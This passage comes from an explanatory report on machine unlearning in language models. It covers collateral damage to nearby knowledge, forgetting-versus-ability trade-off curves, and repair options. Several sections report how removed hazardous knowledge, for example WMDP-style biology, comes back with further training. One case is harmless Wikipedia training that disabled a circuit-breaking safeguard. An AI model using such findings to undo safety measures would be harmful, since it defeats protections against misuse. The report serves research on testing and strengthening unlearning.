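More likely, the questions are easy, perhaps because GPT-5.2 wrote wrong options that are easy to rule out. Scores can fall further on easy questions. A model that starts at 98% can lose 73 points before it reaches the 25% expected from guessing, while one that starts at 59% can lose only 34. Measuring scores from chance level corrects for this, and the gap between 30% and 97% is still very large. But it doesn't correct for clues in the wording. If Zephyr-7B was finding some answers from the style of the options, part of the fall is a loss of test-taking skill.

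The imitation of WMDP's style is another reason for doubt, because if one term can disrupt an RMU model, the model may fail a harmless question phrased like WMDP but answer a plainer version correctly. For ELM, there is direct evidence that the harmless knowledge survived. When Diamant and colleagues started the prompt with other boundary questions and their answers, Zephyr-7B's boundary score rose from 28% to 93%. This did not help with the other four methods, and a user who asks a single question without such examples would still get the wrong answer.

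Diamant and colleagues used published versions of some models and tuned the rest themselves, aiming for the largest drop on WMDP with the smallest drop on MMLU. Those MMLU scores therefore somewhat overstate how well the models kept their general knowledge, while nobody had tuned the models to preserve their performance on the boundary questions.

### How damage changes with distance

Researchers need questions written the same way about near and distant subjects to separate the effect of closeness to the removed knowledge from the effect of question style. Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025) produced 352,961 such questions in *RippleBench*. They took 584 topics from WMDP's biology questions, ranked the 1,000 Wikipedia articles closest to each, and had a language model write five questions per article. For influenza B, the first ten or so articles cover other forms of flu, articles around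 rank 200 cover viruses more generally, and those past rank 500 are unrelated.

In tests of eight unlearning methods on Llama-3-8B, accuracy fell most on knowledge close to the target and, for nearly all the methods, recovered with distance. Gradient difference was an exception and caused steep losses at every distance. ELM produced almost the same curve of accuracy against distance on four model families, so results for one model may be a fair guide to where a method will do damage on another.

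However, scores fell much less on the closest Wikipedia questions than on WMDP's own. Rinberg and colleagues conclude that the methods suppress particular phrasings more than the underlying subjects. If so, part of the fall on WMDP++ probably occurs because its questions imitate WMDP's phrasing, and its boundary scores are a poor estimate of how the model would do on harmless biology questions in ordinary words.

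The correct answer is B or C in 82% of *RippleBench*'s questions. This skew can distort a comparison between two models if unlearning changes which letter a model favours, although Rinberg and colleagues argue that it cannot when both models face the same questions. A damaged model would score 10% if it always answered A and 44% if it always answered C. Some unlearned models may well behave this way, because in several of Diamant and colleagues' tests, damaged models scored exactly 25%, as they would by always choosing the same letter on a balanced test.

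In *PREUNLEARN*, Su, Shah and Le (2026) varied the knowledge they removed. They sorted Wikipedia passages into ten subject domains and drew ten forget sets of 50 passages from each. They ran gradient ascent, NPO and UNDIAL once on each of the 100 sets. UNDIAL trains the model on its own predictions after making the unwanted words less likely. They used two models and measured damage mainly by perplexity, which rises as a model gives a passage lower probability.

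In all six combinations of model and method, average perplexity rose most on the forget set, less on other passages from the same domain, and least on other domains. For one combination, gradient ascent on Llama-3.1-8B, multiple-choice questions were written to test whether the model had also lost answers. The ratio in the last column is this report's own calculation from the average rises in perplexity.

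| Subject of the questions | Perplexity after ÷ before | Loss of accuracy | Collateral damage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget set | 4.97 | 9.3 points | 1 |
| Same domain | 3.49 | 3.6 points | 0.78 |
| Other domains | 2.31 | 2.9 points | 0.52 |

Gradient ascent reduced accuracy on distant subjects nearly as much as on neighbouring ones, so a broad test would probably have caught the damage. The damage may have spread because the method used no retain set. By contrast, RMU on Zephyr-7B caused severe losses in neighbouring subjects and almost none elsewhere. Boundary questions are therefore most useful for testing the methods that look safest on a broad test.

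### Predicting the damage before unlearning

Su and colleagues' collateral damage ratio compares the harm to a set of test passages with the amount of forgetting:

ratio = ln(perplexity after ÷ before, on the test passages) ÷ ln(perplexity after ÷ before, on the forget set)

A ratio of 0 means the test passages were not harmed, 1 means they were harmed as much as the forget set, and anything above 1 means they were harmed more. Dividing by the change on the forget set allows a fair comparison between strong and weak unlearning. But if a method hardly changes the forget set, the divisor is close to zero and the ratio can vary widely. The ratio is also not a share of lost answers. On other domains it was 0.52, while accuracy fell only 0.31 times as much as on the forget set.

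They then tried to predict the ratio for each pair of forget set and test set without running the unlearning, using 80 inputs that describe the length, variety and similarity of the texts. The strongest predictor was the distance between the two sets' average embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. The damage was smaller when this distance was greater.

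Su and colleagues trained three kinds of statistical model on nine domains and tested them on the tenth. A developer would have to choose among the three based on their results on the first nine domains. The statistical model chosen this way explained between 50% and 87% of the variation in the tenth domain, depending on the language model and unlearning method, and did best for UNDIAL.

The order of the predictions matters more than their size when deciding which forget sets to inspect first, but the paper's figures on order conflict. For UNDIAL, the paper reports rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.90 across both language models in one place and 0.59 for Llama in another, apparently from the same procedure.

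The predictor also needs training data, which took 100 unlearning runs to produce for each combination of language model and method. That could be worthwhile for a developer who expects many removal requests. For a single request, it takes less compute to unlearn and test, concentrating the boundary questions on the subjects nearest the forget set.

### Written answers and knowledge holes

Most of these tests are multiple choice, and a model may be able to pick the right letter when it cannot write a sensible answer. Ko, Just and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, asked open questions instead. A question exposes what they call a knowledge hole if it meets four conditions:

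- It is a valid, well-formed question.
- The original model answers it well.
- The unlearned model answers it badly.
- Nobody could answer it from the forget set.

It is hard to write questions about related harmless biology that can't be answered from research papers about dangerous organisms, because those papers also contain a great deal of harmless biology. Ko and colleagues generated 1,000 questions from keywords in WMDP's biology papers, but only 105 were left after they removed invalid questions and those that could be answered from the papers.

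They tested the RMU version of Zephyr-7B that Li and colleagues had released, which Diamant and colleagues also used. Another model graded the answers from 1 to 10. The average grade fell from 7.8 to 4.5, and 45.7% of the answers got the lowest grade, usually because they were incomplete or gibberish. In one case, the model could not write a coherent answer about how virology relates to other sciences. Its MMLU score had fallen only from 58.5% to 57.4%.

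The damage WMDP++ found is therefore unlikely to come only from GPT-5.2's multiple-choice questions. However, both results are about the same small model from 2024, so they are weak evidence of how a much larger current model would respond.

Ko and colleagues trained a language model to search for questions that the unlearned model would fail, and kept the worst cases. This left 75 questions for RMU, of which 98.7% got the lowest grade. The figure is so high because the questions were selected for failure. It is good evidence that the unlearned model has failures that a fixed test would miss, but it does not show how often ordinary users would run into one.

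Three other methods in the same study used TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, as the retain set. Scores on it rose by 1.5 to 4.7 points after unlearning, but between 32% and 75% of answers to questions close to the removed knowledge got the lowest grade. A developer who tested only on the retain set would have concluded that unlearning had improved the model.

*Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) looks for lost harmless knowledge in models that accept images as well as text, but mainly tests them on text. It is still unknown whether a model that has unlearned pictures of weapons also becomes worse at recognising tools or sports equipment.

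### What a sound test set contains

The most complete design so far is SUITE, by Peleg and colleagues. For each topic to be forgotten, it has 16 tiers of harmless questions, ordered by how close they are to the topic. For the Challenger disaster, the closest tier covers other facts about the shuttle, such as the year of its first flight, and distant tiers cover other accidents and space missions. Other questions share only a word with the target (the depth of the Challenger Deep, in an ocean trench) or only a form (how many seconds Usain Bolt took to run 100 metres). A last group tests general knowledge.

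Peleg and colleagues used five methods to remove four topics, one after another, from a small Llama model. The MMLU score started at 58.0% and stayed between 57.2% and 58.9%. Accuracy on the tier of harmless questions closest to the removed topics fell from 44.0% to 17.3% with gradient difference, 24.0% with NPO and 38.7% with their own method. These scores are consistent with a tier of about 75 questions, so the loss with their own method may amount to only four answers.

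The garden firm could adapt this design to the banned pesticide:

| Kind of question | Example | What a low score suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Other facts about the target | Which pests did gardeners use the banned product against? | The model forgot more than how to make it |
| Neighbouring subjects | How should a gardener store a legal pesticide? | Damage to related knowledge |
| Same words, different subject | How does sulphur affect soil acidity? | The model fails on a word from the handbook |
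| Same form, different subject | How do you make leaf mould? | The model fails on any "how do you make" question |
| Mixed requests | How was the banned product made, and what can I use instead? | The model refuses the harmless part too |
| Distant subjects | When should I prune roses? | General damage |

The firm should write roughly 200 questions on harmless subjects close to the removed one and set a separate margin for them. In the opening example, a fall in score from 90% to 25% went unnoticed because only 20 questions measured it and they were counted as part of a larger topic. Scoring those 20 questions separately would have revealed the fall at once.

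All the single-subject questions should have the same authors, the same format and about the same difficulty, so that differences between the groups reflect their subjects. Thaker and colleagues describe a method that learned to tell WMDP questions from MMLU ones by the word "college", which appeared in an introductory line that the testing software added to many MMLU questions. Without that line, its accuracy fell to 37%, worse than chance. The original model should score well but not perfectly on each group, and the correct answers should be spread evenly over the letters. Some questions in every group should require a written answer, since customers will not choose from four options.

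Like all known-good data, these questions must stay out of unlearning and repair, and they should not be used to choose the method's settings. Training on similar questions can reduce damage to nearby knowledge, so Peleg and colleagues keep separate questions for training and testing, and their five most distant tiers appear only in the test. If the firm adds pesticide storage to its retain set, it also needs to test some neighbouring subjects that the retain set leaves out. Otherwise, the test will show only that the model kept what it was just trained on.

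Before unlearning, people who know the subject should check every answer and decide whether the model ought to keep the knowledge behind it. They will disagree about some questions. For example, the chemistry that explains why a banned product is poisonous may also help someone make the product, and a firm worried about misuse may accept losing that knowledge. The firm can put such questions in a separate group and report their score without counting it towards the pass mark.

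## Experiments on how far forgetting can go before useful ability falls

Most unlearning methods have a setting for strength, such as the number of training steps or the weight given to the retain set. A stronger setting usually removes more of the unwanted material but does more damage to the model's other abilities. To find out how much forgetting a method can achieve before the model falls below its pass mark, a developer has to run the method at several strengths and test each resulting model for both forgetting and useful ability. Plotting one score against the other gives a trade-off curve.

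### Reading a trade-off curve

Suppose the garden firm tries two methods on its chatbot, P and Q, at three strengths each.

| Setting | Banned product (lower is better) | Gardening (higher is better) | Beaten on both by |
|---|---|---|---|
| P, weak | 60% | 89% | – |
| P, medium | 40% | 88% | – |
| P, strong | 28% | 80% | Q, strong |
| Q, weak | 62% | 88% | P, weak |
| Q, medium | 45% | 86% | P, medium |
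| Q, strong | 27% | 84% | – |

The firm can discard any setting that another setting beats on both scores. The three that remain form the Pareto frontier, where moving from one setting to another improves one score but worsens the other. The firm wants at most 30% on the banned product and at least 87% on gardening, and none of the three meets both limits. It has to try strengths between the ones it tested or find another method.

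A comparison at a single setting could support almost any conclusion here. P does better if the firm compares the medium settings, and Q does better if it compares the strong ones. If it compares medium P with strong Q, neither does better on both measures, because P preserves more gardening ability and Q forgets more. All three comparisons are accurate, but a developer learns little about which method to use from a paper that reports only one.

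### Unlearning with control

In *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2024) bring every method to about the same retained performance before comparing how much each has forgotten, a procedure they call "unlearning with control". They tested it with six methods and two small language models, Phi-1.5 and Llama-2-7B, on the TOFU benchmark of invented authors.

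1. Score the original model on data it should keep. The measure is extraction strength, which is 1 minus the share of an answer that the model must see before it can complete the rest exactly. If a model needs the first 5 words of a 20-word answer, the extraction strength is 0.75. A good unlearned model scores high on retained data and low on the forget set.
2. Run the unlearning method, then mix the two models parameter by parameter:

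   mixed model = (1 − α) × original + α × unlearned

The mixed model is the original model at α = 0 and the unlearned one at α = 1. Wang and colleagues find the largest α at which the mixed model keeps a chosen share τ of the original's score on retained data, with τ set at 0.95 for Phi-1.5 and 0.90 for Llama-2-7B. Retention falls fairly steadily as α rises, so repeatedly halving the range finds this value quickly. They then compare the mixed models' extraction strength on the forget set.

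They chose extraction strength over four other measures because its scores were the most consistent overall before and after attacks on the model, such as retraining it briefly on the forget set. They preferred mixing to adjusting each method's own settings because mixing changes the model smoothly and needs no further unlearning runs.

The table shows how mixing affected four methods for making Llama-2-7B forget 5% of the authors. The "KL penalty" discourages changes to the model's predictions on retained data.

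| Method | Retained data, before mixing | Forget set, before mixing | Retained data, after mixing | Forget set, after mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.83 | 0.77 | – | – |
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| RMU | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.71 | 0.40 |
| NPO | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.72 | 0.11 |
| Gradient ascent with KL penalty | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.72 | 0.10 |

Before mixing, NPO had the worst forgetting score of the four methods, and gradient ascent had a perfect score because it had destroyed the model. After mixing, at similar retention, gradient ascent with the KL penalty scored best, NPO came a close second, and gradient ascent alone came last, having removed almost nothing. Many researchers had dismissed gradient ascent with the KL penalty, which is an old approach. Wang and colleagues conclude that such variants can match newer methods if the developer tunes the penalty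 well.

τ controls the score on retained data only loosely. A τ of 0.90 should leave a score of at least 0.745, but three of the four mixed models scored lower, and the fourth, gradient ascent, kept 94% of the original model's score. Gradient ascent would have forgotten more if its mix had gone as far as the others did.

The ranking also depends on the retention level, although Wang and colleagues write that it does not. In their results for Llama-2-7B, gradient ascent came third of the six methods when the mixed models had to keep only 40% or 60% of the original's score. At 90% it came last, and NPO rose from fourth to second. The trade-off curves cross, as they do for the garden firm, so a developer should compare methods at the retention level that its pass mark requires.

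Mixing can also make a method look less effective than it is if the method ran for too long. With the KL penalty, extraction strength on the forget set after mixing was 0.095 for five passes through the data but 0.005 for three, which also gave slightly better retention. A developer therefore still has to vary the strength of the method itself, and can use mixing to compare the results.

### A strength sweep on three model families

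In *Where, What, and How to Forget*, Das and Roy (2026) varied the strength of four unlearning methods on Qwen3-8B, Gemma-3-4B and Phi-4-mini, open models from three companies. They measured forgetting by average accuracy on WMDP's biology, cybersecurity and chemistry questions. They measured retained performance as the share of its original score that each model kept, averaged over five general tests, including MMLU.

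Three of the methods were gradient ascent on the whole model, gradient difference, and a method that alters internal representations. The fourth was LOCUS, the paper's own method. It swaps internal activations between a hazardous question and a harmless version of it to find the parts of the model that matter most for the hazardous answer. It then edits only about 1% of the parameters in those parts and steers each edit away from directions that affect retained data.

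Under weak suppression, all the methods kept about 97% to 99% of the original ability on every model, with overlapping error bars. As suppression grew stronger, gradient ascent lost ability fastest. When WMDP accuracy on Qwen3-8B had fallen to around 40%, LOCUS kept more than 92% of the original ability and gradient ascent kept less than 90%. The gap was smaller on the other two models, and on Gemma-3-4B the representation method stayed close to LOCUS until suppression was near its strongest. A developer who needs only mild suppression can therefore choose a method for its cost or simplicity.

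Even the strongest unlearning in this sweep was incomplete. LOCUS reduced Qwen3-8B's WMDP accuracy from 62.1% to 38.9%. Guessing gives 25%, so the model kept 37% of its measurable hazardous knowledge. The sweep does not show how removing the rest would affect general ability.

Another of Das and Roy's experiments hints that general ability falls faster as forgetting increases. They varied the share of Qwen3-8B's parameters that LOCUS could edit. At 1%, WMDP accuracy was 41.2% and the model kept 96.1% of its general ability. At 5%, accuracy was 38.8% and the model kept 91.8%. The first 20.9-point drop in WMDP accuracy came with a 3.9-point loss of general ability, and the next 2.4-point drop came with a further 4.3-point loss, nearly ten times as much per point of forgetting.

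The overall figures for the competing methods contain an error. Das and Roy define retained ability as the average of the five tests, but for three of the four methods the reported average is higher than all five test results. The table compares their figures for Qwen3-8B with averages recalculated from the individual tests.

| Method | WMDP accuracy | Ability kept, as reported | Ability kept, recalculated | Above-chance MMLU score kept |
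|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 39.8% | 87.4% | 79.0% | 75% |
| Gradient difference | 41.3% | 91.2% | 86.9% | 83% |
| Representation method | 42.9% | 94.0% | 91.6% | 88% |
| LOCUS | 38.9% | 95.8% | 95.8% | 94% |

The mistake overstates how well LOCUS's competitors perform, so correcting it strengthens the main result. Still, the error is unexplained and affects the central measure, which is a reason to wait for a replication before relying on the exact numbers.

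### What makes the trade-off worse

The choice of forget set matters as well as the choice of method. Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues, in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it* (2024), built forget sets of 3,000 images that differed in one property at a time and ran the same methods on each. They scored the results against a model retrained without those images:

score = (1 − forget gap) × (1 − retain gap) × (1 − test gap)

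Each gap is the absolute difference in accuracy between the unlearned and retrained models on that set of images. A perfect match scores 1.

The first property was entanglement, or how thoroughly the forget set and retain set are mixed in the model's internal representation. Entanglement is high when the images within each set are widely spread but the two sets have nearly the same average. Every unlearning method scored lower when entanglement was high. The table shows four of these methods on CIFAR-10. Random relabelling trains the model on wrong labels for the forget set. SalUn does the same but changes only the parameters that matter most to the forget set.

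| Method | Score, low entanglement | Score, high entanglement | Test accuracy lost, low | Test accuracy lost, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Further training on the retain set | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.9 points | 3.9 points |
| Gradient difference | 0.94 | 0.80 | 1.3 points | 2.2 points |
| SalUn | 0.78 | 0.62 | 8.2 points | 2.4 points |
| Random relabelling | 0.77 | 0.44 | 6.6 points | 11.4 points |

The last two columns, measured against the retrained model, show that a lower score does not always mean more collateral loss. Zhao and colleagues suggest that relabelling an image also lowers accuracy on similar images in the retain set. That fits the results for random relabelling, but SalUn lost less test accuracy at high entanglement than at low. Its score fell because it forgot too much. It classified only 41% of the forget set correctly, compared with 77% for the retrained model. That is a failure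 for a privacy request, but a developer removing a dangerous subject might not mind.

The second property was memorisation. An example's memorisation score is the model's chance of getting it right after training on it, minus its chance after training on everything else. Ordinary pictures score near zero because the model can classify them from similar ones, while odd or mislabelled pictures score high. Without any unlearning, the original model scored 0.99 for the least memorised images and 0.23 for the most memorised. Between these two groups, the score for gradient difference fell from 0.97 to 0.66, and the test accuracy it lost rose from 2.0 to 7.2 points. SalUn's score rose from 0.77 to 0.89, because its heavy forgetting suits images that a retrained model would also get wrong.

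This is a problem for developers removing random label errors, because a model can learn such errors only by memorising them. It is more encouraging for mixed sets of deletion requests, where the developer may be able to leave the least memorised examples alone. In one of Zhao and colleagues' experiments, the best result came from leaving the least memorised third of the images alone, training further on the retain set to remove the middle third, and using SalUn on the rest. This combination scored 0.97, compared with 0.85 for the best single method applied to all the images at once.

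#### Larger forget sets

The evidence on the size of the forget set is less consistent. Wang and colleagues compared removing 1%, 5% and 10% of TOFU's fictitious authors and concluded that 5% was the hardest. Averages across their six methods support this for questions in new wording, where the extraction strength left in Llama-2-7B was 0.18, 0.33 and 0.21. For the original wording, the averages rise with size, from 0.20 to 0.37 to 0.46. Results also differ between methods, and NPO did best on the 5% set. Because these results compare methods at roughly equal retention, they suggest that removing more data is usually harder, but that the content of the forget set can matter more than its size. Proofs about deletion capacity also predict that accuracy will eventually fall as deletions accumulate.

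#### Repeated requests

Zhao and colleagues also split a forget set of 3,000 images into three random batches and removed them one after another, much as a company would if removal requests arrived separately.

| Method | CIFAR-10, all at once | CIFAR-10, three random batches | CIFAR-100, all at once | CIFAR-100, three random batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Further training on the retain set | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
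| Gradient difference | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.61 |
| SalUn | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.54 |

The final forget set was the same in each case, so the splitting caused the lower scores. But when Zhao and colleagues sorted the images by memorisation and removed the least memorised first, gradient difference scored 0.88 on CIFAR-10, better than when it removed everything at once. A developer could collect requests for a few weeks and sort them before acting, though a legal deadline may not allow the wait.

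These scores combine forgetting with accuracy, so they do not measure how much ability a model loses with each extra request. For language models, *MUSE* (Shi, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark built on news articles and the Harry Potter books, found that existing methods often reduce general ability and work poorly for successive requests or large removals. An overall MMLU score may not show the damage, and it did not when Peleg and colleagues removed four topics one after another.

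### Whether the loss can be avoided

One view is that crude methods cause most collateral loss, and that better ones will remove nearly all of it. The sweep by Das and Roy supports this for general ability. Gradient ascent and LOCUS reached almost the same WMDP accuracy on Qwen3-8B, but on the recalculated figures the model lost 21% of its general ability with gradient ascent and 4.2% with LOCUS, so most of the damage from gradient ascent was avoidable. LOCUS was also selective between dangerous subjects. Removing biology lowered the biology score from 64.8% to 37.8% and changed the cybersecurity and chemistry scores by no more than a point.

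*Machine Unlearning Under Retain–Forget Entanglement* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar claim for knowledge much closer to the target. Its method has two phases. The first raises the model's error on the forget set while protecting retained examples that have little to do with that set. The second adjusts the model to limit the damage to closely related examples without undoing the forgetting. The paper reports better accuracy and more faithful removal than existing methods on several standard datasets. These results show that earlier methods did more harm than necessary, but a better method may still do some.

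Ronchetti (2026), in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, goes further and aims to eliminate the damage to harmless neighbouring abilities. The method runs harmless questions, each matched to a hazardous one, through the model and records which directions in its activations carry most of the signal. It then permits only changes that have no effect along those directions. In the edited layers, protecting 95% of the signal takes up an average of 8% of the available dimensions, which seems to leave plenty of room to remove the hazardous material.

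On Qwen3.5-4B, a version that uses gradient ascent within these limits cut the share of hazardous requests that the model answered from 22.5% to 3.9%, and the model still answered all 519 harmless requests. But this test checks only whether the model answers, not whether the answer is right. Accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions hardly changed, falling from 49.3% to 48.0%. As Ronchetti acknowledges, the model had mainly become more likely to refuse and still had the facts.

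On a different model, Granite-4.2-3B, the method did remove hazardous knowledge, but it also removed general knowledge. The table covers a second version of the method, which edits the weights in one calculation without training. Both results columns show only the part of the score above guessing.

| Share of the harmless signal protected | Hazardous cybersecurity knowledge kept | MMLU knowledge kept |
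|---|---|---|
| 90% | 28% | 36% |
| 95% | 48% | 59% |
| 99% | 82% | 84% |

This is a very poor trade-off curve, since the model loses general knowledge almost as fast as hazardous knowledge. The gradient-ascent version did no better. With 95% of the signal protected, it kept 23% of the hazardous knowledge and 27% of the general knowledge. It still answered 99.8% of the harmless requests, although its MMLU score was 32%, so a developer who relied on the answer rate would have missed the damage.

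Such results fit the opposing view, that some harmful and useful abilities rest on the same knowledge, so removing one must damage the other. Ronchetti gives the example of vaccine design, which draws on much of the same biology as making a virus spread more easily. Das and Roy found slight evidence of this shared knowledge inside their models. They measured how far the directions that carry hazardous knowledge overlap with those that carry general ability. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap was 0.19 to 0.32, compared with about 0.03 at most for randomly chosen directions. The overlap is only partial, which would explain why LOCUS could remove a good deal of hazardous knowledge before general ability fell much.

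These results do not prove that the loss is inherent. Ronchetti's method protects harmless questions that resemble the hazardous ones but has no specific protection for history or mathematics, so some of the fall in MMLU may come from leaving such subjects unprotected. Raising the protected share also makes the whole edit smaller, which would bring back both kinds of knowledge even if they were separate. And two abilities can share directions in today's models without depending on the same facts.

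The two views are easier to reconcile if general ability is considered separately from harmless knowledge close to the target. The case that better methods can avoid most of the loss is fairly strong for general ability, at least down to the level of suppression that Das and Roy reached. It is much weaker for the neighbouring knowledge. Das and Roy did not test that knowledge, Ronchetti tested only whether the model would answer, and the methods tested on WMDP++ removed much of it. To settle the matter, an experiment would need to run the best methods at several strengths and plot forgetting against correct answers to boundary questions. It would also need to compare the unlearned models with a model trained on data filtered to remove the hazardous material. A better method might have preserved any harmless knowledge that the filtered model has but an unlearned model has lost.

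## Repairing or retraining a model that fails

Version B of the garden firm's chatbot forgot the banned product, but its gardening score fell from 90% to 71%. The firm can try several remedies before it pays for a new model. The table lists them from cheapest to most expensive.

| Remedy | What it restores | Cost | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker unlearning | Lost ability, usually in exchange for less forgetting | Another unlearning run | Forgetting and retained performance |
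| Repair training on retained data | Ability that the retained data exercises | A short period of further training | Both, at several points during the repair |
| Earlier checkpoint | What the model could do at that point, plus what it then learns from clean data | All the training since the checkpoint | Both |
| Partial retraining | The part of the model that used the deleted data | Training that part again | Both, on the combined model |
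| Full retraining on cleaned data | Whatever the cleaned data can teach | The whole training run | Every test that a new model needs |

### Weaker unlearning

The firm can reload its saved copy of the original chatbot and run the unlearning again at a weaker setting. It can also mix version B's parameters with the original's, as Wang and colleagues did to compare methods.

Stopping an unlearning run early limits the damage with some methods but can increase it with others. Rinberg and colleagues tested eight successive checkpoints (saved copies) from unlearning runs on Llama-3-8B. With RMU, accuracy kept falling, so stopping early would preserve more of it. With ELM, accuracy on topics near the unlearning target dropped sharply at first and then partly recovered, so stopping early could leave the model at its worst. With gradient difference, some middle checkpoints did better than later ones.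 A developer therefore has to save several checkpoints and test each.

Even the best checkpoint may not be good enough. *Exploring Nonlinear Pathway in Parameter Space for Machine Unlearning* (2025) describes a search through such checkpoints for the one closest to a retrained image model. When the unlearning method had forgotten too little, no earlier checkpoint beat the final one. When it had forgotten too much, an earlier checkpoint was better, but the best one still had an average gap of 1.04 from the retrained model, compared with 0.43 for the paper's own model-blending method.

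A developer that finds a good checkpoint should keep that exact copy, because repeating the run may not reproduce it. *Model Collapse Is Not a Bug but a Feature in Machine Unlearning* (2025) reports unlearning runs that diverged completely despite having the same settings and random seeds, apparently because of a common memory-saving technique.

### Repair training and the return of removed knowledge

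Repair training is ordinary training on retained data, which helps the model recover performance it lost during unlearning. Some unlearning methods include it as a step. *Synthetic Forgetting without Access* (2025) describes a method that first erases whole classes from a classifier with large updates, then trains it with smaller updates on retained examples only. According to the paper, this second phase carries no risk of relearning because the forgotten classes are no longer in the data.

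That is often false in language models. *A mean teacher algorithm for unlearning of language models* (2025) describes a Llama-2 7B model that had memorised a set of BBC news articles and then unlearned some of them. Its MMLU score fell, so the researchers trained it further on a general set of instructions and answers, which was unlikely to contain any of the news. The first three columns show, out of 100, how closely the model's text matches the correct text.

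| Model | Facts in removed articles | Removed articles word for word | Facts in retained articles | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.2 | 56.3 | 55.2 | 40.0% |
| After unlearning | 40.2 | 12.3 | 51.6 | 33.2% |
| After repair training | 58.1 | 14.3 | 53.8 | 40.8% |
| Retrained without the articles | 33.1 | 21.8 | 55.0 | – |

The repair restored all the lost general knowledge, but also three-quarters of the removed facts (17.9 of 24 points). A developer who retested only MMLU would have called it a complete success. The model's ability to recite the articles hardly returned and stayed below the retrained model's, so the repaired model might satisfy a publisher who objected to copying, but not anyone who wanted the information gone.

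Facts that come back easily with retraining were probably still in the model's parameters. Deeb and Roger (2024) tested this in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* by making a model forget a set of unrelated facts, retraining it on some of them and asking about the others. Learning the date of one event doesn't help a model guess the date of another, so any improvement on the untaught facts had to come from knowledge the model still had. With three unlearning methods, the models regained at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model had on the untaught facts after the same training. These accuracies include correct guesses, so the share of knowledge regained was somewhat lower.

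Even when Deeb and Roger ran RMU strongly enough to cut accuracy on retained questions to 25%, the level of guessing, further training brought back most of the forgotten facts. Invented birthdays, which the model had learned in a short extra training stage, were harder to recover, with a recovery rate below 35% for two of the three methods. Benchmarks such as TOFU also teach their facts in an extra stage, so they may make unlearning look more permanent than it is for knowledge from a model's main training.

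The further training in these experiments used facts from the forget set, which no developer would knowingly put in a repair set. But harmless text can have a similar effect. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested a safeguard called circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal activations on text about biological threats. Training on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly made the safeguard ineffective.

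The form of the repair data seems to matter more than its subject in bringing back forgotten material. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) made a model forget ten of TOFU's invented authors, then trained it on one of two sets of questions. One set contained other questions about the same authors, such as where they were born. The other contained questions about the full names of different authors, worded almost the same as the forgotten questions. The second set brought back more of the forgotten names with all three unlearning methods. After one run of gradient ascent, the first set brought back none, while the second brought names back after only a few updates. In another test, meaningless filler text brought back Harry Potter trivia about as well as passages about Harry Potter.

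By this account, a repair set full of questions like "How do you make leaf mould?" could revive the garden firm's instructions for making the banned product. Yoon, Hong and colleagues suggest rewording the forget set in many sentence forms before unlearning. In their experiments, this made the knowledge less likely to return and reduced the loss of ability, so there was less to repair.

*Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) suggests a cause, based on small networks that researchers can interpret directly. Erasing a concept changed the weights only slightly, and unrelated training then moved them mostly back along the same line. It is uncertain whether this also explains the results in large language models.

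A repaired model may do better on the forgetting test simply because it has recovered its general ability and guesses better. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026), which studies models of linked facts, therefore compares the repaired model with a retrained one that has had the same further training. If only the repaired model improves, the unlearning must have left some of the forgotten information in it. The paper also cites work on image models in which training on retained data alone restored the forgotten material for most unlearning methods, but not in a retrained model. *Synthetic Forgetting without Access* treats training on retained data alone as safe.

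A developer therefore has to repeat the forgetting test after every repair, even when the repair data looks harmless. Yoon, Hong and colleagues found that recovery can peak partway through training, so a single test at the end may miss the worst version or reject a run that produced a better one earlier. The test questions also need checking, because a repaired model might score higher by learning test tricks. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions.

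The model should also be tested again after it is compressed. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) found that storing the parameters at lower precision did not restore forgotten knowledge, but the mean-teacher paper cites a case in which it did.

Suppose repair training raises version B's gardening score from 71% to 88% but also raises its score on the banned product from 26% to 52%. Version B now passes the gardening test but no longer passes the banned-product test, so the firm has to discard it and go back to a saved copy.

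### Returning to an earlier checkpoint

A checkpoint saved before the model trained on the unwanted data is unaffected by it. The developer can resume training from that checkpoint on cleaned data, which removes the unwanted data's influence as completely as retraining from scratch would.

How much training a developer must repeat depends on when the model first saw the unwanted documents. O'Brien and colleagues trained their models on 500 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of general text and then on 50 billion tokens of more specialised text. If the unwanted documents appeared only in the second stage, a developer could restart from a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) made before that stage and repeat 9% of the training. If they were scattered through web text from the start, as hazardous biology usually is, no useful checkpoint exists.

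One shortcut is to run an unlearning method on an earlier checkpoint, record how the parameters change, and apply the same change to the final model. *Revisiting the Past* (2025) tried this with standard methods on TOFU. The methods usually did worse this way than when applied directly to the final model, and worse than the paper's own method, which is designed to use checkpoints. Saved checkpoints are therefore most useful as places to restart training.

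### Retraining only the affected part

*Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) describes SISA, a method that reduces the computation needed to retrain a model after a deletion. The developer splits the data into shards, trains a separate model on each and has the models vote on the answer. Each shard is divided into slices, which the developer adds one at a time during training, saving a checkpoint before each. When someone asks for a deletion, the developer retrains the affected model from the checkpoint saved just before the slice containing that record was added.

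Suppose the garden firm had divided its 10,000 documents evenly among 20 shards. To delete one document, it would retrain on the other 499 in that shard instead of on all 9,999 that remain, which is about a twentieth of the work. With many slices per shard, it would repeat only about two-thirds of that retraining on average, or about a thirtieth of the work of retraining on everything.

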